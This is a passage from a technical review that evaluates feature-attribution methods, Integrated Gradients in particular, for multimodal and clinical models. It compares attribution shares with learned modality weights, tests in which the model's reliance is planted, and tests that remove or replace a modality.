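A high λ therefore indicates that a modality is easy to match with the patient's other data, but a modality that is hard to match can be more useful for prediction. Suppose that four modalities reflect a patient's long-term illnesses, while the fifth records a sudden drop in blood pressure that doesn't appear in the others. The fifth modality is hard to match and gets a low weight, even if the drop is the best sign that the patient will die.

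The study's alignment results mostly fit this account. The researchers counted an embedding as aligned if at least one of its five nearest neighbours came from the same patient. The two kinds of text aligned best of any combination, at 45%, perhaps because both go through the same type of language model. The best combination of three modalities added demographics, at 40%, and these three have the highest weights. Time series have the lowest weight and consistently made alignment worse. However, radiology reports stayed separate from the other modalities throughout training in two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, which is evidence against the account. The individual losses would show whether the account is right, but the researchers don't report them.

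The weights may also have helped cause the IG shares they were meant to predict. By the end of pre-training, the loss term for time series counted only about a third as much as the term for discharge summaries, so the time-series encoder received a weaker training signal. The researchers then froze this encoder. If its embeddings were poor, the classifier would have gained little from using them, and IG would give them a low share. Pre-training with equal weights and computing IG again would test this explanation, but the study does not include such a run.

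### Accuracy with and without time series

Golovanevsky and colleagues trained models on many combinations of modalities, which allows a comparison with accuracy. They measured AUROC, given here as a percentage, and averaged it over ten random starts. Their supervised baseline has the same structure as the contrastive classifier but was not pre-trained on matching patients.

| Mortality AUROC | Four modalities, without time series | All five modalities |
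|---|---|---|
| Contrastive classifier | 62.98 ± 2.52 | 61.44 ± 3.42 |
| Supervised baseline | 66.92 ± 3.04 | 73.19 ± 2.62 |
| Modality-Gated LSTM | 62.82 ± 7.47 | 76.93 ± 2.82 |

Time series rank last by both learned weight and IG, but adding them to the other four modalities raises AUROC by 6.3 points in the supervised baseline and 14.1 points in the gated LSTM. If the spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, both gains are around five times their standard errors. The gated LSTM gives time series the smallest of its five weights and still gains the most from them, so the weight is a poor measure of how much the modality helps that model.

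The contrastive classifier, the one IG was applied to, gains nothing from time series. Its AUROC falls by 1.5 points, a difference small enough to be chance. A low IG share for time series may therefore accurately describe this classifier, which seems to have made little use of them, but it doesn't show that time series matter little for predicting death.

The same calculation is also possible for demographics and X-rays, but not for the two kinds of text, because the study's published results include no four-modality model that leaves out either discharge summaries or radiology reports.

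| Change in AUROC from adding the modality to the other four | Demographics | Chest X-rays | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, contrastive classifier | −1.74 | −3.01 | −1.54 |
| Mortality, supervised baseline | +2.17 | +0.17 | +6.27 |
| Mortality, gated LSTM | +3.20 | +3.23 | +14.11 |
| Phenotyping, contrastive classifier | −0.12 | −0.31 | +1.17 |
| Phenotyping, supervised baseline | +0.52 | +0.98 | +0.30 |
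| Phenotyping, gated LSTM | +1.15 | +1.55 | +1.04 |

IG agrees least with the measured gains in phenotyping with the contrastive classifier. Of the three modalities, only time series improve this type of classifier, by 1.17 points, which is well above the spreads of 0.2 to 0.3. But their IG share is 0.086, compared with 0.250 for demographics and 0.207 for X-rays, neither of which helps.

Radiology reports show a similar mismatch between their IG share and their effect on a smaller model. Adding them to a contrastive classifier that uses discharge summaries, X-rays and demographics lowers mortality AUROC from 75.94 to 62.98 and raises phenotyping AUROC from 62.93 to 67.21. In the five-modality classifiers, however, their IG share is large for mortality and small for phenotyping. The mortality result is not necessarily an error by IG, because a model can rely heavily on an input that makes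 it less accurate.

All of these differences are between separately trained models, so they measure the information in the data more than what any one model relies on. The study doesn't report a direct test of reliance, which would replace the time-series embedding in the trained five-modality classifier and record how much the predictions change.

Golovanevsky and colleagues can fairly conclude that, on one dataset, weights from pre-training and IG shares from a later classifier both rank discharge summaries first and time series last, and that the full rankings agree for mortality. Their claim that IG validates the weights used in the gated LSTM goes beyond this evidence, because that model has different encoders. Its good performance with five modalities doesn't validate the weights either, because they did not compare it with a gated LSTM that uses equal weights. With four modalities,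 their gated LSTM did worse than the supervised baseline in one of three combinations for mortality (62.82 against 66.92).

They also point out that models with discharge summaries performed best, which fits the high IG share. But nine of the ten combinations they tested include discharge summaries. The exception, radiology reports with demographics, had a mortality AUROC of 61.34 in the contrastive classifier, and adding discharge summaries changed it to 61.23. A high rank for discharge summaries would be worrying in any case, because clinicians write them at the end of a stay, when they know whether the patient survived. The researchers don't describe removing this information. The modest AUROC suggests that the models didn't make full use of it, but an IG share of 0.264 doesn't show whether they used it at all.

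### Other comparisons

Golovanevsky and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have published IG shares and learned weights side by side for whole modalities. Other studies use both but cannot show whether the two agree. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* reports IG scores and learned coefficients, but the IG scores explain the separate model for each modality, while the coefficients combine those models' predictions. In *Deep Unfolding Multi-modal Image Fusion Network via Attribution Analysis* (2025), a network merges infrared and ordinary images using weights calculated from IG, so the two agree by design.

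In *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning*, Hussain, Masood and colleagues (2026) used a gate, IG and the removal of inputs to examine their model's prediction for one patient with fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). The model takes a chest X-ray and its radiology report as inputs. The predicted probability was 0.9995 with both inputs, 0.9994 with the report alone and 0.6558 with the X-ray alone. The gate's values run from 0 (all text) to 1 (all image) and averaged 0.10, so the gate and the removal test both suggested that the model relied mainly on the text. IG gave the highest scores to the words "effusion" and "pleural", but the researchers ran it only on the words of the report, with no image present, so it could not measure each modality's share. They warn against reading gate values as percentages of contribution, and one patient could not establish a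 general pattern.

Two medical studies compare weights or built-in contributions with Shapley-based scores instead of IG. In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection*, a final network combines scores from separate classifiers for genes, brain scans and cognitive tests. The average size of its first-layer weights is almost the same for every modality, and slightly larger for the two main types of scan. SHAP ranks the gene score clearly first. The researchers' explanation is that the gene score adds information the other inputs lack, while the scans overlap. Another possible reason is that first-layer weights don't account for the size of the inputs or the effect of later layers.

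*Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) found better agreement. Its model calculates how much each modality contributes, and the researchers compared these contributions with Shapley values from two other classifiers trained on the same data. All three rankings put brain scans first on an Alzheimer's dataset, and behaviour and environment first on another. Since each ranking came from a different model, the agreement suggests that these modalities are informative in the data, but it can't confirm that the built-in contributions describe the model that produced them.

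The most thorough comparison comes from outside medicine and uses plain gradients. *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (Jiang, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify items in a graph using two kinds of connection. Two research papers, for example, might be connected by a shared author or a shared subject. The network computes an embedding for each kind of connection and combines them with learned attention weights that add up to 1, much as a multimodal network combines its modalities. The researchers trained each network with 100 random seeds, recorded the attention weight and gradient-based share for each kind of connection in every run, and calculated the rank correlation between the two across runs.

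| Kendall correlation across 100 runs | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.439 | 0.053 | 0.700 |
| HAN-GCN | 0.414 | 0.601 | 0.860 |

The datasets are ACM, DBLP and IMDB. HAN also uses attention within each kind of connection, to choose among neighbouring items, and HAN-GCN does not. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and the attention weights ranges from almost nothing to very strong, so a good match on one dataset or network doesn't imply a good match on another. On DBLP, removing the attention within each kind of connection raised the correlation from 0.053, which is not statistically significant, to 0.601. Some positive correlation is expected because the attention weight multiplies both the embedding and the gradient that flows back through it, which makes the near-zero result for HAN on DBLP more striking.

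A correlation across runs does not test the same thing as the rankings in the hospital study, because two measures can be perfectly correlated and still rank the inputs differently. For example, three runs might give the first of two kinds of connection attention weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and gradient shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The two measures are perfectly correlated, but in every run the first kind has the larger attention weight and the second has the larger gradient share. Jiang and colleagues note that their correlation measures consistency and not necessarily correctness.

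They also changed the attention weights in the trained networks, either putting all the weight on one kind of connection or dividing it equally. On ACM and DBLP, using only the better kind worked nearly as well as the learned weights, while using only the other was much worse. For HAN-GCN on IMDB, where the attention and gradients agreed most closely, the learned attention had concentrated almost entirely on one kind of connection, but equal weights gave better results.

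## Tests on models whose reliance is known by construction

To test whether an attribution method is correct, and not just consistent with learned weights, researchers need a model whose reliance they already know. They can get one by building a dataset in which only one modality predicts the label, training a model on it, and confirming that the model predicts the label well. They then check whether the method gives that modality the largest share of the attribution.

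### Making sure that the model uses the cue

Adding a cue that perfectly predicts the label does not establish what a model relies on, because the model may not need the cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier test that gave pictures of dogs and birds backgrounds that always matched the label, and whose designers assumed that a correct attribution would fall only on the background. They found that a model trained on these pictures was also accurate from the animals alone, so attribution to the animals could have been correct.

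They solve this by making the original content less informative. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the new label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.8, an accuracy of 95% on a large test set is therefore strong evidence that the model uses the cue. With r = 0.5, only the cue is informative.

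Zhou and colleagues used r = 0.5 with photographs of easily confused bird species, adding artefacts such as watermarks or blurring to one of the two classes. They tested five attribution methods, not including IG, and none consistently placed nearly all the attribution on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image.

For text models, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) adds a control model trained on the original data, without the cue. If the control scores at chance on test examples that contain the cue and the main model scores close to 100%, the main model must be using the cue.

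### One set of inputs, two deciding modalities

Hasić and colleagues published a multimodal test of this kind in August 2026. Each input combines an image of a coloured handwritten digit, a, with a text record containing a number, b. The researchers drew a and b independently, with all 100 pairs equally common, so neither modality gives information about the other's number.

They trained one classifier to predict a (image-biased), one to predict b (text-biased) and one to predict the pair (balanced). Each uses Gemma-3-4B, an open model that accepts images and text, with a small network on top. The classifiers' test accuracies were 95.4%, 100% and 95.0%, respectively. A classifier that ignored the image could identify the digit only about 10% of the time, so the image-biased classifier must rely on the image.

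Hasić and colleagues ran seven attribution methods on 100 inputs for each biased classifier and counted a hit when the deciding modality received the larger share of the attribution. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for individual features from altered inputs, and EAGLE searches for evidence that is sufficient or necessary for the output. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues introduced InterSHAP in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) is Hasić and colleagues' own method.

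| Method | Image share when the image decides | Hits | Image share when the text decides | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 83.9% | 94.3% | 77.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 35.4% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 67.7% | 30.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 57.3% | 26.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 2.0% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 4.8% | 100% |

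A rule that always answered "image" would score 100% on the image-biased classifier and 0% on the text-biased one. Input×Gradient is only slightly better, with an average hit rate of 53% over the two classifiers, compared with 50% for the rule. Its image share falls by less than 7 points when the decision moves entirely from the image to the text. A researcher who tested only the image-biased classifier would have seen 94.3% and concluded that the method works. MM-SHAP leans towards text, so it would look accurate if tested only on the text-biased classifier.

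A method's lean towards one modality also determines how much an analyst can learn from a single result. Suppose a classifier is equally likely to be image-biased or text-biased. If Input×Gradient ranks the image first, the probability that the classifier is image-biased rises from 50% to only 94.3/(94.3 + 88.0), or 52%. KernelSHAP also leans towards the image, so when it ranks the image first, that probability is 62%. But when KernelSHAP ranks the text first, the probability that the classifier is text-biased is 99%, because KernelSHAP almost never ranked the text first for an image-biased classifier.

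### Where a lean can come from

Hasić and colleagues don't explain these biases. Pooling may contribute to the bias in Input×Gradient, because an image usually has many more features than a short record.

Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP as an alternative to measuring lost accuracy. They give the example of a model that correctly judges that a picture of a dog does not match a caption about a cat. The model would also answer "no match" without the picture, so removing the picture would not change its accuracy even if the model had used it. MM-SHAP is therefore based on the model's output rather than its accuracy. It replaces random subsets of words with a mask token and random subsets of image patches with zeros, then estimates the Shapley value of each word and patch from the resulting outputs.

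Parcalabescu and Frank compared six models against an even split between image and text. They found that one model was balanced, one leaned towards the image, and four variants of a third leaned towards the text. The Gemma results suggest that an even split may not be a neutral reference point, since MM-SHAP gave the text 55% when only the image mattered.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lean towards text in other methods that rank words and image patches together. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of these methods put no image patch among the ten most important items, but ranked option letters and punctuation highly. This is weaker evidence than a test with planted reliance, because the models' true reliance is unknown. To correct the lean, Yuan and colleagues mask each whole modality, calculate the two modality Shapley values, and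 rescale the image scores to match. The masking then sets each modality's share, and the attribution only ranks items within a modality.

### Separating interaction from single-modality effects

The two methods with perfect hit rates, InterSHAP and CMA, also replace whole modalities. CMA first searches for a counterfactual, a nearby version of the image and text that changes the predicted class. Generative models propose the edits, and the classifier's scores determine which ones to keep. CMA then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited modalities and calculates

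$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing)$$

$$\Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here v is the log-odds of the original prediction against all other classes. Using log-odds avoids the softmax problem that affects attributions of single logits. The brackets list the modalities in their original form, so v(I) is the value for the original image with the edited text.

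Suppose v is −2 with both modalities edited, 3 with only the original image, −1.5 with only the original text, and 4 with both originals. The image effect is 5, the text effect is 0.5 and the interaction is 4 − 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. These add up to 6, the whole change in v. Ordinary Shapley values would divide the interaction equally, giving 5.25 for the image and 0.75 for the text.

InterSHAP masks a modality instead of editing it. With two modalities, its formulas reduce to the same three quantities, so the main difference is what replaces the missing modality. This test favors both methods, because if a classifier ignores the text, replacing the text doesn't change its output and the text effect is zero. Their success therefore confirms that intervening on a whole modality detects reliance on that modality, which is close to true by definition.

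The choice of substitute for a missing input still affects the result. SHAPE also works with whole modalities, but it measures accuracy and replaces missing inputs with blanks. For the image-biased classifier, it assigned 87.8% to the interaction and 10.0% to the image. The classifier may have failed without a record because it had never been given blank text, even though the record's content was unnecessary. The image would then appear to help only when the text was also present.

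Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on a harder problem, using synthetic data in which each modality is a list of about 100 numbers. When they applied it to an "exclusive or" rule, it assigned 0% to interaction if one modality held all the information and 99.7% if the answer required both. For networks trained on the same data, the figures were 0.2% and 98.0%. Scores for individual cases were less exact, averaging 85.8% for the network when the answer required both modalities, with a standard deviation of 12.1.

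The interaction score for such data fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. Part of the fall may come from the formula, which only counts interactions between pairs. If a model's output changes only when all four modalities are present, the formula assigns 67% to interaction and the rest to single modalities, although no modality has any effect alone. A score below 100% on a model with five hospital modalities therefore doesn't prove that any of them has a separate effect.

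Hasić and colleagues give no hit rate for the balanced classifier, since no single modality is the right answer. Instead, they corrupted its image or text in steps of 10% and found that CMA's share for the corrupted modality fell towards zero. The share had to be zero once the modality was fully blanked, because the modality was then identical in all four combinations and could have no effect.

### Planted shortcuts

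In the same study, the researchers also planted shortcuts in a small part of the training data. In a digit task, a 3×3 marker in the corner of the image indicated class 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line of text naming a site revealed the label in another 2%. In a set of 2,182 chest X-ray studies with reports, a hospital marker burned into the image indicated "abnormal" in 6% of studies. They kept only test cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut despite contradictory evidence.

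They then tested whether these cases had unusual attribution profiles. For each method, they measured how far a case's scores were from those of its neighbours in a reference group of 200 digit inputs or 100 X-ray studies. The AUROC measures how well this distance separates shortcut cases from normal ones.

| Method | Detection AUROC, digits | Detection AUROC, X-rays | Overlap with the image marker, digits | Overlap with the image marker, X-rays |
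|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | – | – |
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Each method's scores are compared with its own usual scores, so a constant bias towards one modality cancels out. Input×Gradient still performed poorly, so this bias is not its only weakness. But the samples are small, with at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray studies in each group. With ten cases in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.13, so 0.460 is consistent with guessing.

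Detection also depends on the shortcut changing which modality the model relies on most. With the marker, the X-ray image's share under CMA rose from 18.8% to 77.7%, and the report's fell from 71.7% to 15.7%. A misleading phrase in the report might not have changed the usual pattern, because the classifier already relied mainly on reports. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts can look typical.

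Real shortcuts are also less regular than a marker in a fixed place. An X-ray and its report contain overlapping information, unlike the digit and the number, which are independent. CMA's developers obtained its strong results on tasks they chose themselves, although InterSHAP, developed by other researchers, matched it on hits and detection. CMA is also slow, at 45 to 71 seconds per input, and needs generative models for each kind of data.

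### How much of this applies to Integrated Gradients

Hasić and colleagues did not test IG. Input×Gradient gives the same scores as IG with a zero baseline only in special cases, such as linear models. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that the scores also match for any network in which multiplying all inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, such as a ReLU network without bias terms. In these networks, the gradient is constant along the path from zero to the input, so its average along the path equals its value at the input.

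Hesse and colleagues extend the result to functions that satisfy F(αx) = αᵏF(x), for which IG equals Input×Gradient divided by k. The product a·b has k = 2, which is why its IG scores at (2, 3) were 3 and 3 and its Input×Gradient scores were 6 and 6. Both methods give the same modality shares because k cancels.

Gemma's attention and normalisation layers generally break this property, but the two methods can still behave alike in practice. *Jacobian Scopes* found nearly equal scores for them on Gemma models, though only for text. IG with a zero baseline may therefore share the lean towards images, but this is an untested guess.

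Bastings and colleagues included IG in their tests with planted words. They inserted special tokens into film reviews and online comments so that one token, a combination of two, or the order of two determined the label. They then measured each method's precision, the proportion of these tokens it ranked at the top. On BERT, IG with a zero baseline matched Input×Gradient in all nine tests, with precision between 0.29 and 0.59. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline raised IG's precision in seven tests and left it unchanged in two. The length of the plain gradient had much higher precision, between 0.87 and 1.00.

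The order reversed on an LSTM, where IG with a zero baseline, applied to the logits, scored 0.67 to 1.00, while gradient length scored only about 0.5 on most of the two-token cues. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences are large. A method that passes a planted test on one architecture may therefore fail on another.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested IG on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. For questions about a single object, they measured how much of the attribution on the image fell on that object. IG placed 71% there and Input×Gradient 43%. But IG's result depended on a grey baseline that matched the typical background. With a black baseline, it placed only 27% on the object. They also chose each method's baseline and pooling rule by how well they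 worked on these questions, which probably inflates the results. The test evaluates only attribution to pixels, so it does not show whether IG would divide attribution correctly between the picture and the question.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found little difference between IG and Input×Gradient on two nonlinear tasks. The correlations between their rankings and the true ranking were 0.403 and 0.400 on one task, and 0.432 and 0.431 on the other. IG had a slightly higher correlation on a linear task, at 0.559 against 0.521. Katakam's own method had the highest correlation on all three tasks.

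The benchmark also measures how much attribution goes to columns of pure noise. In the task based on interactions, 14 of the 20 columns were noise, and IG gave them 53% of the total absolute attribution. If the noise columns had been one modality and the informative columns another, IG would have ranked the noise modality first.

This may not be entirely an error in IG. Katakam derives the true scores from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained network. The network reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, so it must have memorised some of those errors. It may have used the noise columns to do so, in which case IG would be correct to give those columns some credit. The benchmark has no check of which columns the network uses, such as the control model of Bastings and colleagues or the flipped labels of Zhou and colleagues.

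## Tests that remove or replace a modality in a trained model

Researchers can use planted cues only in models they train for that purpose. To test a hospital model trained on real records, they have to change its inputs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) proposes that a faithful account of how a model uses its modalities should predict what the model does when someone removes a modality or supplies a missing one. An account can meet this criterion even if the model is wrong about the patient, and meeting it doesn't show how the network computes its output.

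### Sixteen attribution methods on brain scans

In an early systematic test, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh trained networks to tell low-grade from high-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The networks took four MRI sequences as input: T1, T1C (T1 with a contrast agent), T2 and FLAIR. Each sequence is a scanner setting that brings out different tissue. The five networks, one for each split of the data, averaged 87.81% accuracy.

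The researchers used each sequence's Shapley value for test accuracy as the reference, replacing absent sequences with zeros. For each of 16 attribution methods, they ranked the sequences by the sum of their positive scores and measured the Kendall correlation with the Shapley ranking. Three methods produced one map for all four sequences, so they gave no ranking. The table shows seven of the others, along with a localization score from a second experiment.

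| Method | Rank agreement with Shapley values | Localization score, synthetic tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.87 ± 0.16 | 0.23 ± 0.14 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.80 ± 0.27 | 0.49 ± 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 ± 0.39 | 0.22 ± 0.19 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 ± 0.33 | 0.22 ± 0.25 |
| Plain gradient | 0.47 ± 0.16 | 0.19 ± 0.13 |
| Feature ablation | 0.27 ± 0.44 | 0.19 ± 0.23 |

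Four sequences form six pairs, so five networks give 30 pairs. If the correlations are averages over the five networks, as seems likely from their values, IG put 4 of the 30 pairs in the wrong order, Input×Gradient 2 and the plain gradient 8. Input×Gradient would then have ordered only two more pairs correctly than IG. IG's large spread is also consistent with it ranking the sequences perfectly for three networks and no better than chance for one.

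Occlusion and feature ablation did worse than IG, even though both methods alter the input. They remove small regions one at a time, while the reference removes whole sequences, and the effects of small removals may not add up to the effect of a large one.

In the second experiment, Jin and colleagues used a generative model to create scans with round or irregular tumours, where the shape represented the tumour's grade. The shape matched the label in every T1C image and in 70% of FLAIR images, while T1 and T2 contained no useful information. A network trained on these scans reached 95.70% accuracy. To find out which sequence it used, the researchers tested it on images in which T1C and FLAIR contradicted each other. The network followed T1C, with 99% accuracy when T1C had the correct shape and 0% when FLAIR did.

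The localization score is

$$\mathrm{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m r_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

where φ_m is the importance of sequence m and r_m is the fraction of that sequence's positive attribution that falls inside the tumour. Here T1C has an importance of 1 and the others 0, so the score is simply the fraction for T1C. IG's score of 0.22 means that 78% of its positive attribution on the decisive image fell outside the tumour.

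A method can rank modalities well and still mark the wrong features because the ranking depends only on each modality's total attribution. If T1C gets a total of 10 and FLAIR 5, T1C ranks first whether its attribution falls on the tumour or on healthy tissue. Removing the whole T1C image can't reveal the mistake because it removes both the tumour and the healthy tissue. The localization score doesn't test the ranking. A method that put nearly all its attribution on FLAIR would still score 1 if the little it put on T1C fell inside the tumour.

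The two results come from different networks, one trained on scans of real patients and the other on synthetic scans, so they don't show IG succeeding and failing on the same model. The localization score may also be too strict. The label depends on the tumour's outline, and pixels just outside the edge reveal its shape just as well as pixels just inside. The researchers also blurred the maps slightly, which spreads attribution across the edge. But this can hardly explain a score as low as SmoothGrad's 0.03. The neurosurgeons in the study gave SmoothGrad the highest average rating of all 16 methods, although they rated only a few maps and often disagreed.

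### Masking the features that Integrated Gradients ranks highest

Later studies of transformers suggest that IG finds features that matter, but not reliably the ones that matter most. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) tested IG and two attention-based methods on three tasks: predicting film genres from posters and plots, screen types from app screenshots and wireframes, and hate speech from tweets with images. They masked the top-ranked 5% to 30% of features in each modality by setting them to zero, then compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking the same number of random features.

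They used an ordinary transformer and their own FL-I²MoE, which has separate components for evidence unique to one modality, evidence shared between modalities, and evidence that works only in combination. All three attribution methods beat random masking on every dataset with both architectures. A method that multiplies attention by gradients caused the largest drops, ahead of IG.

Random masking is a weak baseline, because even a crude method should find some useful features. The test also cannot check modality shares, because Kim and colleagues selected the top features within each modality separately. Multiplying every image score by ten would have changed IG's modality shares but not the features they masked. They interpret the larger drops in FL-I²MoE as evidence of more faithful explanations, but a more fragile network would also show larger drops.

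In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA 1.5, which turns an image into 576 visual tokens and passes them to a language model with the words of a question. The researchers replaced some tokens with an average visual token and counted how many objects the model no longer identified. To rank tokens by IG, they asked the model whether the object was in the image and calculated each token's contribution to the logit for "Yes". They also tested a smaller related model, LLaVA-Phi.

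| Correct answers lost (%), LLaVA 1.5 / LLaVA-Phi | Describing the image | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens and their neighbours (33 on average) | 71.79 / 82.89 | 51.28 / 86.48 | 86.67 / 96.23 |
| The 40 tokens ranked highest by IG | 48.72 / 61.49 | 35.90 / 26.64 | 50.00 / 56.60 |
| 40 random tokens | 2.44 / 8.51 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Removing the object did more damage than removing IG's top tokens in all six comparisons, even though it removed fewer tokens. IG's tokens still mattered far more than random ones, so Agarwal goes too far in citing this result as evidence that gradient-based explanations are ineffective for multimodal models.

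The comparison also favoured the object tokens. Neo and colleagues kept only images in which covering the object with noise made the model fail, so they already knew that removing the object would usually make it fail. They also ranked tokens using the "Yes" logit alone, which can contain effects that cancel in the probabilities, and applied that ranking to tasks with different outputs. Another possible reason is that neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information, so removing scattered top-ranked tokens may leave enough for the model to recognise the object, whereas removing the whole object leaves no copies of that information.

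Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, repeated the test with IG scores for the output they were measuring, either the correct class or the coordinates of a box around the object. With LLaVA 1.5 7B, replacing the object tokens lowered classification accuracy from 58.10% to 19.44%. Replacing a similar number of the tokens with the highest IG scores lowered it to 43.95%, and replacing random tokens lowered it to 56.58%.

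The gap nearly disappeared when a newer model, InternVL-3.5, had to draw the box. Removing the object lowered its success rate from 72.64% to 11.27%, and removing IG's top tokens lowered it to 16.21%. When the same model had to name the object, removing the object lowered its success rate from 83.30% to 33.19%, but removing IG's top tokens lowered it only to 71.00%. How well IG finds the decisive features can therefore depend on the task as well as the model. These experiments removed only image tokens, so they do not show whether IG divides attribution correctly between image and text.

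### Covering one part of a modality at a time

Gapp and colleagues calculate their modality contributions without gradients. They divide each modality into parts, such as image patches, words or table entries, cover one part at a time and add up the absolute changes in the output:

$$m_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\bigl|f(x^k) - f(x^k_{i,l})\bigr|$$

Here x^k_{i,l} is patient k's input with part l of modality i covered, and m_i is modality i's share of the total change in the model's output. If the model has several outputs, the changes in all of them count. The calculation does not take the model's accuracy into account.

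Four networks trained on the same chest X-rays and reports had very different shares. The AUC in the table is the average over 14 labels.

| Image encoder and text encoder | Image's share of the output change | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet and a small network | 59% | 0.892 |
| ResNet and LLaMA II | 18% | 0.927 |
| Vision transformer and LLaMA II | 13% | 0.966 |
| Vision transformer and a small network | 2% | 0.904 |

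The network that responded most to the image performed worst. The same small text network reached 0.921 without any image, while the ResNet reached 0.677 from images alone. An attribution method that gave most of the credit to text, the more informative modality, would therefore be wrong about this network.

The number of parts may affect these shares, because the sum covers 196 image patches but only one text part per word of the report. But it cannot explain the differences in the table, because all four networks had the same number of patches. Because the shares use absolute values, small random changes also add up instead of cancelling, as described earlier for pooled IG scores.

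### Attribution to modalities that nobody measured

Removal tests start with a complete record, but in practice many records are already incomplete, and the model receives a substitute for whatever is missing. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) measured how much attribution these substitutes receive. The study included 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and trained models to predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months.

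Each person had six modalities: cognitive tests, demographics, MRI, a PET scan for amyloid protein, spinal-fluid markers and a genetic test. Kamalov hid every combination of the last four and calculated exact modality Shapley values for the resulting predictions. He compared five ways of handling the hidden modalities and measured the attribution against two references, a random sample of training patients and a single average patient.

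| What the model received for a hidden modality | Attribution to hidden modalities, random patients as reference | Attribution to hidden modalities, average patient as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average values | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Values estimated from the other modalities | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Average values and a flag marking them as missing | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| A learned placeholder | 13.5% | 19.7% |
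| Nothing (the network skips the modality) | 13.1% | 19.0% |

With random patients as the reference, 12% to 23% of the attribution went to modalities that the model never received for the patient being explained. With all four hidden, the share was 28% to 45%. The single zero in the table occurs because the average patient was both the substitute and the reference, so there was no difference to attribute.

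IG has the same problem because it works on the numbers the network receives. Suppose a hospital system fills in a missing potassium value with the average of 4.1. The network's calculation is the same as for a patient with a measured value of 4.1, so any method that scores the network's inputs must give both patients the same score. With a zero baseline, IG usually assigns some credit to a test that nobody ran. It assigns none if the baseline is the average, as in Kamalov's table, but it also assigns none to a real measurement of 4.1.

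This credit may be accurate about the model, which does respond to the substitute if a different one would have changed the prediction. A missing test can also be informative, because whether someone has a PET scan in this dataset depends on the study site, the study phase and their consent. Kamalov acknowledges that his measure cannot separate the effect of invented values from the effect of knowing that a test is missing. But a clinician who reads that the PET scan contributed 20% will assume that there was a PET scan. Golovanevsky and colleagues avoided this problem by including only patients with all five modalities, which a hospital using the model could not do.

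Kamalov also restored the hidden data and recorded how the predictions changed. Restoring the PET scan moved the predicted probability by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on the strategy, and restoring the genetic test did so in 3% to 10%. But hiding modalities lowered the average AUROC by only 0.015 to 0.028, so a modality can change many individual predictions with little effect on overall accuracy.

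### Inputs the model has never encountered

The main objection to all these tests is that a record with a zeroed or shuffled modality may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to removing pixels. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds that the measured importance may therefore come from the model's behaviour on impossible inputs. For example, a model that becomes erratic when it receives a black X-ray may appear to rely on X-rays even if it ignores the details of real ones.

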